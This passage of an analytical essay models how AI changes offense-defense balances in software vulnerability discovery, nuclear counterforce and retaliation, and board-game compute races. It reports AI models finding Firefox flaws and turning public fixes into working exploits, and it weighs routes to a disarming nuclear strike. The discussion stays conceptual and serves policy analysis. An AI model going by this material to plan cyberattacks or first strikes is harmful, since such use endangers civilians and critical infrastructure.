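A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's makers never intended, such as read private files. Vulnerabilities seem more like a country's main airfields, which cannot be replaced in a few weeks, than like Iran's launchers, which Iran kept bringing back into service during the war. Any one version of a program contains some number N of these flaws. When the makers fix one and every user installs the fix, that flaw is gone for good, even for someone who was about to find it.

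In software, defenders work through the target list, removing flaws one at a time, and attackers can use any that remain. If defenders can remove them all, better AI will eventually stop helping attackers, however much computing they buy. But nobody knows how many flaws there are, whereas McNamara had a census to count from.

### Attack gains first, then defense

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for zero days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers do not. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four zero days in Windows.

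Let a be the chance that the attacker finds a given flaw, and d the chance that the defender finds and fixes it. The attacker can use the flaw only if the first happens and the second does not, so

flaws open to attack = N × a × (1 − d)

If both sides search equally hard, a and d are the same number, x, and the formula becomes N × x × (1 − x). For a program with 1,000 flaws:

| Share each side finds | Found by the attacker | Of those, fixed by the defender | Open to attack |
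|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 70% | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 90% | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The number of open flaws peaks at 25 percent of the total, when each side has found half. At low effort, two random searches seldom turn up the same flaw, so the defender rarely fixes one the attacker has found. Past the halfway point, the attacker mostly finds flaws that the defender has already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice a wall along half of it, because an invader can go through the gap.

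An attacker with unlimited computing would find every flaw, so a would equal 1 and N × (1 − d) flaws would be open. This limits the attacker's gains, and the limit falls as the defender improves.

The result assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left, and that a flaw is closed to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. The assumption of proportional discovery matters much less than the others. If each unit of effort instead finds a fixed share of the remaining flaws, as in the saturating formula for warheads, the peak is still 25 percent, although the decline after it takes longer.

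### The last few flaws

McNamara could stop at 400 warheads because only small towns were left, but a software defender who has closed 90 percent of the flaws cannot stop there. In the table, 90 flaws are still open at that point, and an attacker may need only one.

Developers therefore build programs in layers. Antipov (2026) explains in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that an attacker needs at least two flaws to take over the Firefox browser. One must be in the code that displays web pages, and the other must let the attacker escape the "sandbox" that isolates this code from the rest of the computer. Suppose each layer has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard.

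| Share each side finds | Open flaws per layer | Chance the attacker has one in a given layer | Chance the attacker has one in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.9% |

Fixing the last few flaws provides nearly all the protection, whereas on the destruction curve the first weapons do most of the damage. A defender who has fixed 90 percent of the flaws has gained little protection against a skilled attacker. The second layer of defense helps only once the first has almost no flaws left.

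### A contest with a known number of flaws

In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of real software, so N was known, which is rare. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams together found 54 of them, or 86 percent, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They fixed 43, or 68 percent. The average cost was about $152 per task.

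Fixing lagged behind finding, which in the model leaves more flaws open to attack. If an attacker's tools independently found 86 percent of the flaws and the defender had fixed 68 percent, 27 percent would be open, slightly more than the peak for two evenly matched sides. If the attacker's tools found the same 54 flaws, the 11 unfixed ones would be open, or 17 percent of all the flaws.

The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Software engineers have long used planted errors to estimate how many real ones a program contains. If the systems caught 86 percent of the planted flaws and were equally good at finding real ones, the code had about 21 real flaws and the systems missed three. That estimate is almost certainly far too low, because the teams had limited time and the real flaws, having survived years of searching by people, were probably harder to find. Eight months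 later, Firefox's developers fixed about 20 times as many in a single month.

### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). In February 2026 its engineers began searching the code with the strongest available AI models. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* gives 61 fixes for February, 76 for March and 423 for April. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given to only a few organizations, found 271 of the April flaws. Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity, meaning a user could fall victim just by visiting a malicious page.

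Part of the jump came from code that older tools had covered badly. Developers had relied on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that fuzzing is notoriously poor at finding ways out of the sandbox and that AI covers that code much more fully.

In April, Mozilla's engineers wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could at last find them all. Mythos had missed no category of flaw that people can find, and an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it did find. The engineers thought future models were unlikely to uncover kinds of flaw beyond human understanding, because Firefox is built from modules so that people can reason about it. They also argued that attackers had long profited from flaws that people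 could find and machines could not, since an attacker can spend months looking for one, and that attackers lose this advantage when discovery becomes cheap.

The figures since April are consistent with a shrinking stock of vulnerabilities, but they do not prove it. Antipov reports that from February to late October Mozilla released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same months of 2025, or about 1,350 fixes based on the 2025 average. Mozilla released 560 of them from February to April, which leaves about 130 a month since then. That is less than a third of the April rate but six times the 2025 average. The estimate is rough, and Mozilla may have searched harder in some months than in others.

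Counts of flaws in individual releases are even less helpful. Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*), and Firefox 159, released the same month, fixed 167 (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group many of the memory flaws its own staff found under one public entry and now publishes a separate notice for each, so the count can rise with no change in the software.

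The best evidence that the list is not empty came in November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), after Mozilla had spent nine months searching the same code with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When one model stops finding flaws, the total it has found may be well short of N. The 81 flaws are compatible with Mozilla's claim that N is finite, but they count against the idea that defenders are close to finding every flaw.

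### New code adds flaws

Mozilla's engineers were describing the flaws already in Firefox, but programmers add new ones as they change the program. The number of flaws therefore settles at a steady level above zero, like the number of launchers that an enemy keeps replacing. If programmers add 20 flaws a month, the number settles at 200 when defenders remove 10 percent a month, and at 40 when they remove half.

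AI can speed up both the creation and the removal of software flaws. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that even security fixes can introduce new flaws. Mozilla warned in a footnote to its April post that AI-written code might outgrow human understanding, so that flaws multiply at least as fast as the ability to find them. If AI doubles the amount of code programmers write and the new code has no fewer flaws per line, defenders have to remove flaws twice as fast to keep up.

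Software has one advantage over a missile force, because the defender can inspect new code before it goes into service. If a check before release catches 90 percent of the 20 new flaws each month, only two get through, and if the defender removes 10 percent of existing flaws a month, the number in service settles at 20 instead of 200. Murphy and Stone cite a case in which Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time to fix it before release. Mozilla now also checks its new code for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe described essentially the same condition in 2019, writing that defenders would clearly come out ahead if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. The main open question about N is whether AI will make new code cleaner or only more plentiful.

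### When both sides find the same flaws

The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently is the one most likely to overstate the attackers' prospects. Two people who read the same code notice different things, and Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a RAND study in which separate searchers rarely found the same flaw. But two copies of the same AI model may well find the same flaws. In the extreme case, the attacker and the defender find identical flaws, and the defender fixes every one the attacker knows.

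The Firefox security team has already seen some overlap. Its blog, Attack & Defense, described an increase in duplicate reports and said that outside researchers had been racing some of the team's internal tools. The team responded by giving its own automated searches a seven-day head start. Duplicates would also become more common if the stock of flaws were shrinking, since more searchers would be looking for fewer flaws. The team could count duplicates to estimate N, the way biologists estimate a fish population by checking how many fish in a second catch carry tags from the first. The estimate would be too low if everyone used the same AI model, because the searchers would keep finding the same flaws and miss the rest.

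Overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find protects a defender only if the defender searches first, with a model at least as good as the attacker's. An attacker with GPT-6 Cyber in the summer of 2026 could have found 81 Firefox flaws that Mozilla's tools had missed. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* notes that Mythos can also attack networks by itself, which Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed. The companies have so far given defenders early access, but how long that head start lasts depends on how quickly rivals catch up.

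### Fixes that arrive late

A fix protects users only after they install it, and publishing it can briefly make them less safe. Firefox is open source, so Mozilla's fixes are public before most users have them, and an attacker can study a fix to find the vulnerability.

Turning a published security fix into a working attack used to take skill and speed. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Using about $1,000 of computing, it produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. An attacker using this method does not have to find any flaws, because the defender has already found them.

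The effect grows with the number of fixes. If each fix is public for ten days before users receive it, 21.5 fixes a month leave about seven flaws exposed at any moment, and 423 a month leave about 140. Cutting the wait to three days reduces the 140 to about 42. These numbers are upper limits, since many fixes reveal little that an attacker can use. All 140 flaws were already in the browser before their fixes became public, and a capable attacker might have found them then. The delay mainly helps less capable attackers, who could not have found the flaws on their own.

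Mozilla has halved its release cycle and moved to weekly updates. It has also resumed keeping some tests secret until a fix ships, because a test for an old flaw can reveal how the flaw worked. It cannot eliminate the wait before a fix ships, because a browser update needs several days of testing. According to Antipov, Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers at different times, so that an attacker who learns of a flaw in one layer would still have to find one in another. It has not announced a date.

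Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. Mozilla can do this better than most because Firefox updates itself on most computers.

### Organizations that do not patch

Murphy and Stone call organizations "trailing-edge" if they run old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Forty percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had trained any staff in security in the past year.

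Suppose a share u of organizations install every fix at once and the rest never do. Those that install the fixes have N × x × (1 − x) open flaws and the others have N × x, so the average across all organizations is N × x × (1 − u × x). The table shows this average as a percentage of N.

| Share each side finds | Everyone patches | 80% patch | 32% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 42% |
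| 90% | 9% | 25% | 64% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 68% |

The curve peaks at x = 1/(2u). If fewer than half of organizations install their fixes, the peak lies beyond 100 percent, so the average never falls and every improvement in search helps attackers. The last column is too pessimistic about British businesses in one respect, because a company without a policy may still update within a month, and much software updates itself. It is too optimistic in another, because attackers can also learn about flaws from the published fixes. When defenders search more, attackers therefore learn of more flaws they can use against organizations that never update.

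These organizations survived with weak defenses partly because attackers were short of people. Murphy and Stone cite an estimate that turning a known flaw into a working attack took a skilled person about three weeks. If there is a one in ten chance that a small company would pay a criminal $20,000, attacking it is worth $2,000 on average. That is a poor return on three weeks of skilled work but a good one on $1,000 of computing. AI could therefore make many such companies worth attacking even if it never finds a new flaw.

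Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, doubts that the question has one answer. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he examined nine proposed advantages for defenders and nine for attackers, and found that AI strengthens some, weakens others and does not affect the rest. One of the attackers' advantages is that they choose their targets. Large technology companies and banks can pay for skilled teams around the clock, but smaller organizations cannot. In the United States, state and local bodies run much of the critical infrastructure, such as water systems, and Lohn considers these systems too numerous and varied to defend equally well.

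An armed force that wanted to disrupt an enemy's economy would probably start with systems that never update, such as some water utilities, rather than with browsers. One usable flaw can be enough to get into such a utility, so the attacker would gain little from finding a second. Better AI would help mainly by reducing the work each attack takes, which would let the same staff attack many more utilities at once.

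## What AI would have to achieve to undo nuclear retaliation

When a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, the first warheads to arrive do far more damage than later ones, so an opponent who stops only some of them does little to reduce the total damage.

McKinzie and colleagues reprint a table from McNamara's December 1964 memorandum that estimates what Soviet warheads would do to American cities. The table assumes 10-megaton warheads and a US population of about 210 million.

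| Delivered warheads | Killed, limited fallout protection | Killed, fallout shelters for everyone | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 million (42%) | 53 million (25%) | 39% |
| 200 | 116 million (55%) | 74 million (35%) | 50% |
| 400 | 143 million (68%) | 95 million (45%) | 61% |
| 800 | 164 million (78%) | 118 million (56%) | 71% |

Suppose the Soviet Union would otherwise deliver 800 warheads in retaliation, and the United States can stop some of them by destroying them before launch or shooting them down. With limited fallout protection, the table then gives:

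| Share of the retaliation stopped | Warheads that arrive | Americans killed | Lives saved per additional warhead stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 164 million | – |
| Half | 400 | 143 million | 52,500 |
| Three-quarters | 200 | 116 million | 135,000 |
| Seven-eighths | 100 | 88 million | 280,000 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 880,000 |

Stopping half of the warheads prevents only 13 percent of the deaths. Stopping seven-eighths still leaves 42 percent of the population dead, a much larger share than McNamara thought would destroy the Soviet Union. Because each additional warhead adds fewer deaths than the one before, the returns to disarming the attacker increase, and stopping the last 100 warheads prevents more than half of all the deaths.

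The table does not go below 100 warheads, but it implies a minimum death toll for smaller attacks. If the attacker hits the most crowded places first, a smaller attack kills at least as many people per warhead as a 100-warhead attack. Eight warheads would therefore kill at least 7 million people.

McNamara's warheads were ten megatons each, much larger than a typical modern warhead. By blast area, 100 of them equal about 760 of the 475-kiloton warheads that some American submarines carry, so each surviving warhead would matter less today if blast caused most of the deaths. If fire caused most of them, 100 of the 475-kiloton warheads would threaten more than 50 million Americans, based on the estimate by McKinzie and colleagues that 124 would threaten a quarter of the population.

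### What partial success is worth

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment wrote a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs* on whether AI will end mutual assured destruction. Discussing it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy described two schools of thought about destroying only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Most academics think destroying 90 percent of the weapons means little if the other 10 percent would still devastate the attacker's country. American policy has long favored limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

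McNamara's numbers support either school, depending on what a government thinks will happen if it does not strike. If it expects peace, a strike that destroys half of the Soviet force leads to 143 million American deaths that would not otherwise happen. If it is certain that a full Soviet attack is coming, the same strike saves 21 million people, and one that destroys seven-eighths of the force saves 76 million. The prospect of partial success is therefore a poor reason to start a war in peacetime, but it is a strong temptation for a government that expects to be attacked.

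An attacker can also combine two imperfect systems. If a first strike destroys a share s of the N warheads that would otherwise arrive, and missile defense stops a share d of the rest, then

warheads that arrive = N × (1 − s) × (1 − d)

For N = 800:

| Share destroyed before launch | No missile defense | Defense stops half | Defense stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 400 | 80 |
| 90% | 80 | 40 | 8 |
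| 99% | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |

Two systems that each stop 90 percent of warheads together do as well as one that stops 99 percent. Even if that leaves an average of only 0.8 warheads arriving, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one arrives, assuming each gets through or fails independently.

The attacker also has to succeed against every type of weapon. In 1964 McNamara noted that Soviet land-based missiles, submarines and bombers could each do severe damage alone. The Department of Defense memorandum concluded that even a "very good" defense against one type had limited value. Similarly, a modern attacker who found every truck-mounted missile but missed the submarines could still suffer severe damage.

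### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Modern submarines are quieter than the ocean, and Winter-Levy said that they sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed a single boat could face as many warheads as McNamara's table lists in its first or second row, although each would be smaller.

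AI might help find submarines by combining weak signals. A model could compare sonar recordings with magnetic readings, which a steel hull disturbs, and with satellite radar images of the faint wake that a moving submarine can leave on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also describes satellites that measure depth with lasers and could detect submarines down to 200 meters in clear weather. Pimpale expects satellites to only glimpse submarines, so underwater drones would have to follow them.

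Better pattern recognition could make submarines easier to find by reducing false contacts. As a rough example, suppose ten submarines are hiding in 40 million square miles of ocean, which the searchers divide into 400,000 squares. If their sensors wrongly flag one empty square in a thousand, the searchers get about 400 false contacts along with the real ones. With a better model that makes this mistake a hundredth as often, they get about four.

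The harder task is locating every submarine at the same time. If searchers have an independent 95 percent chance of knowing where each of ten submarines is at a given moment, they know where all ten are 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent, they know 90 percent of the time. The task is easier with fewer submarines at sea, and most countries keep only part of their fleet at sea in peacetime.

The other side can create false contacts again by playing submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers. It can also build quieter boats, sabotage sensors, or keep its submarines close to home, where its own forces can protect them, as Russia and China generally do. Winter-Levy cited a study in which Tom Stefanick examined such moves and countermoves and judged that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least 20 years.

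From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realized, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Even so, the Navy was never able to destroy all the submarines at once.

No country has shown that it can now undo nuclear retaliation. Pimpale notes that the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028.

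### Following launchers on the road

Russia and China put some of their long-range missiles on large trucks, which can hide under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting. AI is already good at recognizing trucks in huge collections of images, and armies parade these launchers in public, so there are plenty of training pictures.

Once a launcher moves, the area it might be in grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. A truck driving at 40 miles an hour could be anywhere within 20 miles after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square miles. After ten minutes, the area is about 140 square miles. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which reduces both figures. In most public studies, the attacker destroys the launcher by bombarding the whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area takes far fewer of them.

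AI can shorten the delay between taking a picture and recognizing the truck, but a missile from the United States still takes nearly 30 minutes to reach Russia or China. The attacker would have to keep watching the truck and redirect the warhead in flight, or fire from much closer. Pimpale suggests submarine-launched missiles on a low path, which could cover 2,000 kilometers in about ten minutes.

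The defender's countermeasures are simple and don't require advanced AI. Doubling a mobile launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in. Lalwani cited a paper by Thomas MacDonald that also lists netting over roads, dummy launchers and, in a war, attacks on the satellites. Iran kept launchers in service through a long American air campaign that used AI to select targets, although the bombs were conventional and Iran had tunnels ready.

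The defender's alert level may matter more than any of this technology. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attack could hit them without tracking them. He therefore considers a strike "out of the blue" the most feasible kind. Russia and China could inexpensively reduce this risk by keeping more of the launchers on the road.

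### Shooting down the remainder

Pimpale's plan depends on missile defense, because some weapons will survive even a good first strike. He calls current defenses grossly inadequate, since the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles and each has a 55 percent chance of a hit. If the United States fires four at each incoming missile, it has a 96 percent chance of stopping that missile, but it can engage only eleven missiles. Its chance of stopping all eleven is about 63 percent. That estimate is optimistic, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other three.

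AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, predict their paths and design lighter interceptors. But a model needs examples of an enemy's decoys to learn from, and the enemy can hide them or stage misleading tests. Winter-Levy estimated that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

Defending some cities also shifts the attack elsewhere. The January 1964 study by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering calculated how missile defenses would affect an attack by 400 five-megaton missiles, assuming that everyone already had a fallout shelter and that other weapons had hit American military targets.

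| Areas defended | Total cost, including shelters | Americans who survive | Missiles needed to kill half the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.8 billion | 52% | 450 |
| 15 | $15.1 billion | 58% | 620 |
| 30 | $23.2 billion | 62% | 770 |
| 60 | $35.9 billion | 66% | 830 |

The defenses save so few people because the attacker's best plan is to bomb undefended cities first. Defending 60 areas for another $30 billion raises survival by 14 percentage points. Bombers could still reach cities defended only against missiles, so the study paired missile defense with bomber defense.

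Against a small force, defense looked much better. In a later memorandum to Johnson, McNamara estimated that a thin defense could hold American deaths below two million in an attack by 75 Chinese missiles, and possibly prevent any deaths if China had no more than 25. Against the Soviet Union, his analysts found that deaths would be very high whether the defense covered no cities, 25 or about 52, according to the Office of the Historian. He expected the Soviets to add enough missiles to overwhelm the defense. China is now following the same logic with its 320 new silos, which make its force too large for a thin defense to be enough.

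Even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and a government could smuggle a bomb into a port.

### Stopping the order to fire

An attacker could instead try to stop surviving forces from receiving orders. The American system for nuclear warning and command has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI is already good at finding software flaws, so it might help an attacker disable some of these systems or delay a decision to retaliate by the minutes needed for other parts of the attack.

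Winter-Levy considered this the hardest possibility to assess from outside. The attacker cannot rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and the accuracy of a simulation depends on how much the attacker knows about a secret system. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to retaliate after the loss of its command.

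Destroying missiles in their silos also depends on timing. In 1964 McNamara calculated that American missiles would do most to limit damage if the Soviets waited at least an hour before attacking cities. If a country instead fired as soon as its sensors detected incoming missiles, its silos would be empty when the attacker's warheads landed.

### Cheaper interceptors and faster research

Pimpale expects AI to do most of the engineering behind satellites, interceptors and missiles, so a country with a large lead could build all of them at once. His argument therefore does not rely on a single breakthrough in sensors. He illustrates the leading country's advantage with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralizing it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor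 to $100,000 while the cost of the rival's missile stayed the same, the defender could afford to stop them all.

That example requires a hundredfold cut, but the same article forecasts that AI could reduce military hardware costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. The defender would still lose the race, because it needs several interceptors for each missile and the attacker can add cheap decoys. (Pimpale's longer essay speaks of cuts of "orders of magnitude.")

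Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard, judging by Pimpale's own evidence. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the cost of what they sell, including materials and factory work. If AI did all the research and office work for free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the remaining costs by 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks parts would get cheaper too, since a satellite's star tracker can sell for more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. That may well be true of specialized electronics, but it is less likely for rocket fuel and launches.

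*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers faster science instead of cheaper production. In its scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so by 2040 the field has made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines went on its first patrol, sensing technology would be 50 years ahead of what the submarine's designers expected at the end of its service life. One possible advance is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea.

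The tenfold rate is an assumption, and the OpenAI researchers say there is no sound way yet to project AI's effect on science. They also leave open whether AI can make discoveries on the scale of quantum code-breaking. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, which makes such discoveries more plausible. But unlike a proof, which a computer alone can check, a submarine detector has to work in storms, near shipping lanes and against a crew trying to avoid it. Pimpale himself notes that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run the experiments.

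### What each case depends on

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build a disarming capability once it had a large enough lead. His case requires the rival to fall behind and stay behind while the leader launches thousands of satellites and interceptors. This buildup would be very hard to hide. In his longer essay, he considers disguising weapons in orbit as a data center, but one spy could expose the scheme.

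Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case depends on a rival having time to react. Their main worry is a rapid jump in AI that one country could exploit before others adjust. Winter-Levy pointed out that better software for analyzing data a country already collects would be almost invisible from outside, so a rival might not know that its launchers had become easier to find.

A hidden jump of this kind would improve the search for weapons much sooner than it would provide missile defense. In the earlier example with 800 warheads, an attacker that secretly reached 90 percent destruction but had no missile defense would still face 80 warheads. Reducing that to eight would require interceptors, which take years to build in plain sight. For the next several years, at least, this makes Winter-Levy and Lalwani's conclusion more convincing. The conclusion is weaker for a country with only a few dozen warheads,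 where a hidden improvement in tracking could leave few enough survivors for existing defenses to have a chance of stopping them.

The two sides also disagree about who benefits from repeated moves and countermoves. Pimpale expects the country with better AI to adapt faster at every round. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that hiding is easier than finding, and that a defender can often manage with old technology. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a related argument by RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI could improve deception as much as detection and so act as a "fog of war machine." The defender also has an advantage in McNamara's table, because each additional warhead that gets through is worth most when few others do. If few would otherwise get through, saving ten more helps the defender far more than destroying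 ten out of 800 helps an attacker.

Doubt would restrain leaders from attacking even if the technology worked. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that listed, with complete certainty, the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. Nobody could test the whole attack beforehand, and the first real attempt would have to succeed everywhere within minutes.

Winter-Levy also noted that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. That is weak evidence, because American planners in 1949 doubted that their bombs could force a surrender. Leaders who thought an enemy strike was imminent might also accept much worse odds than leaders at peace.

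More accurate missiles could also make it easier for a leader to order a first strike. Pimpale argues that they would let an attacker use very small warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. But the danger from a submarine the attacker missed would be the same.

Both sides expect trouble even if retaliation remains possible. A government that fears for its weapons may build more of them, launch on warning, or let junior commanders decide when to fire. Each of these steps makes a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy added that trucks carrying nuclear missiles will have more accidents if they drive faster. Horowitz (2026) argues that the surer governments are that they can retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI dangerously. He notes that the United States, China, Britain and France have all said they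 will keep AI out of key decisions about using nuclear weapons.

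## Whether an AI lead keeps its value against an improving rival

A warhead that reaches a city does the same damage however many warheads the other side owns. The 400 warheads that McNamara thought adequate would kill as many Soviet citizens whether the Soviet Union had 200 missiles or 2,000. A fighter aircraft, by contrast, loses value when enemy fighters improve. Britain's Spitfire Mark V was among the best fighters in the world in early 1941. By the end of that year it flew as fast as before but was worth much less, because the German Focke-Wulf 190 outclassed it.

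A nuclear warhead gives an absolute advantage, which does not depend on how good the opponent's warheads are, while a fighter gives a relative advantage, which lasts only while it is better than what it meets. The American strategist Bernard Brodie saw in 1946 that the atomic bomb's advantage was absolute. If 2,000 bombs were enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, he wrote, it would matter little that one side had 6,000. This holds as long as the smaller force can survive an attack and get through the other side's defenses. Brodie also concluded that the armed forces, whose chief purpose had been to win wars, now had to avert them. West Point's Modern War Institute quotes that passage in an essay on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field).

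A rival's progress in AI can erode some of the advantages that AI supplies but not others. Software that picks out airfields in satellite images is useful until it has found them all, and a rival's better software does not change that. Telling a real missile launcher from a decoy is a contest, because the enemy can use its own AI to make better decoys.

### Computing power in a board game

Board games are the clearest case of relative advantage, since a player's only aim is to beat an opponent. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how much computing power increases playing strength in Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns only by playing against itself. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800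 versions of them during training, and had the versions play one another 1,024 times per pair. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so he also knew the highest strength any player could reach.

He rated the players on the Elo scale that chess uses, where the difference d between two ratings gives the stronger player's chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

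Between random play and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training computing added about 500 Elo points. Returns were logarithmic, so the chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two players' computing. By the Elo formula, a player with twice as much computing wins about 70 percent of games (Jones rounds this to two-thirds), and one with ten times as much wins 95 percent.

| Own computing | Rival has 1 | Rival has 10 | Rival has 100 |
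|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.98% | 99.7% | 95% |

Whether a given amount of computing is enough depends on how much the rival has. If the rival's computing stays fixed, the returns flatten quickly, and a player with ten times as much has little left to gain. If the rival matches every increase, the player still wins only 50 percent of the time, despite using ten times as much computing at each step.

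Jones noticed that a much simpler game gives nearly the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of computing, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as much computing as its opponent wins exactly two-thirds of the time. He suggested that a Hex program might in effect hold a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its computing, though he thought the match could be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), by Neumann and Gros, reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

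### What a ceiling does to a lead

Once a program plays perfectly, more computing cannot improve it. Suppose perfect play on some board takes 64 units of computing. The leader has eight times as much as the follower, and both double their computing every year. With Jones's slope of 500 points:

| Year | Leader's computing | Follower's computing | Games the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2 | 93% |
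| 1 | 32 | 4 | 93% |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 93% |
| 3 | 128 | 16 | 85% |
| 4 | 256 | 32 | 70% |
| 5 | 512 | 64 | 50% |

In year 5 the leader still has eight times the computing power, but the lead no longer gives it any advantage. The first player in Hex can always win with perfect play, and Jones had each program move first in half of its games, so two perfect programs split them. His real curves bend more gently near the top, so the decline would start a little earlier and take longer.

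Perfect play quickly becomes harder to reach as the game gets bigger. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. Jones's best program mastered the 9×9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card. At the same rate, the commonly used 11×11 board would take about six days, and a 19×19 board nearly 100,000 years. The last figure extrapolates far beyond his data, but it shows how a game can have a ceiling that no player will reach. War is more complex than any of these games, and the two sides can change the conditions they fight under.

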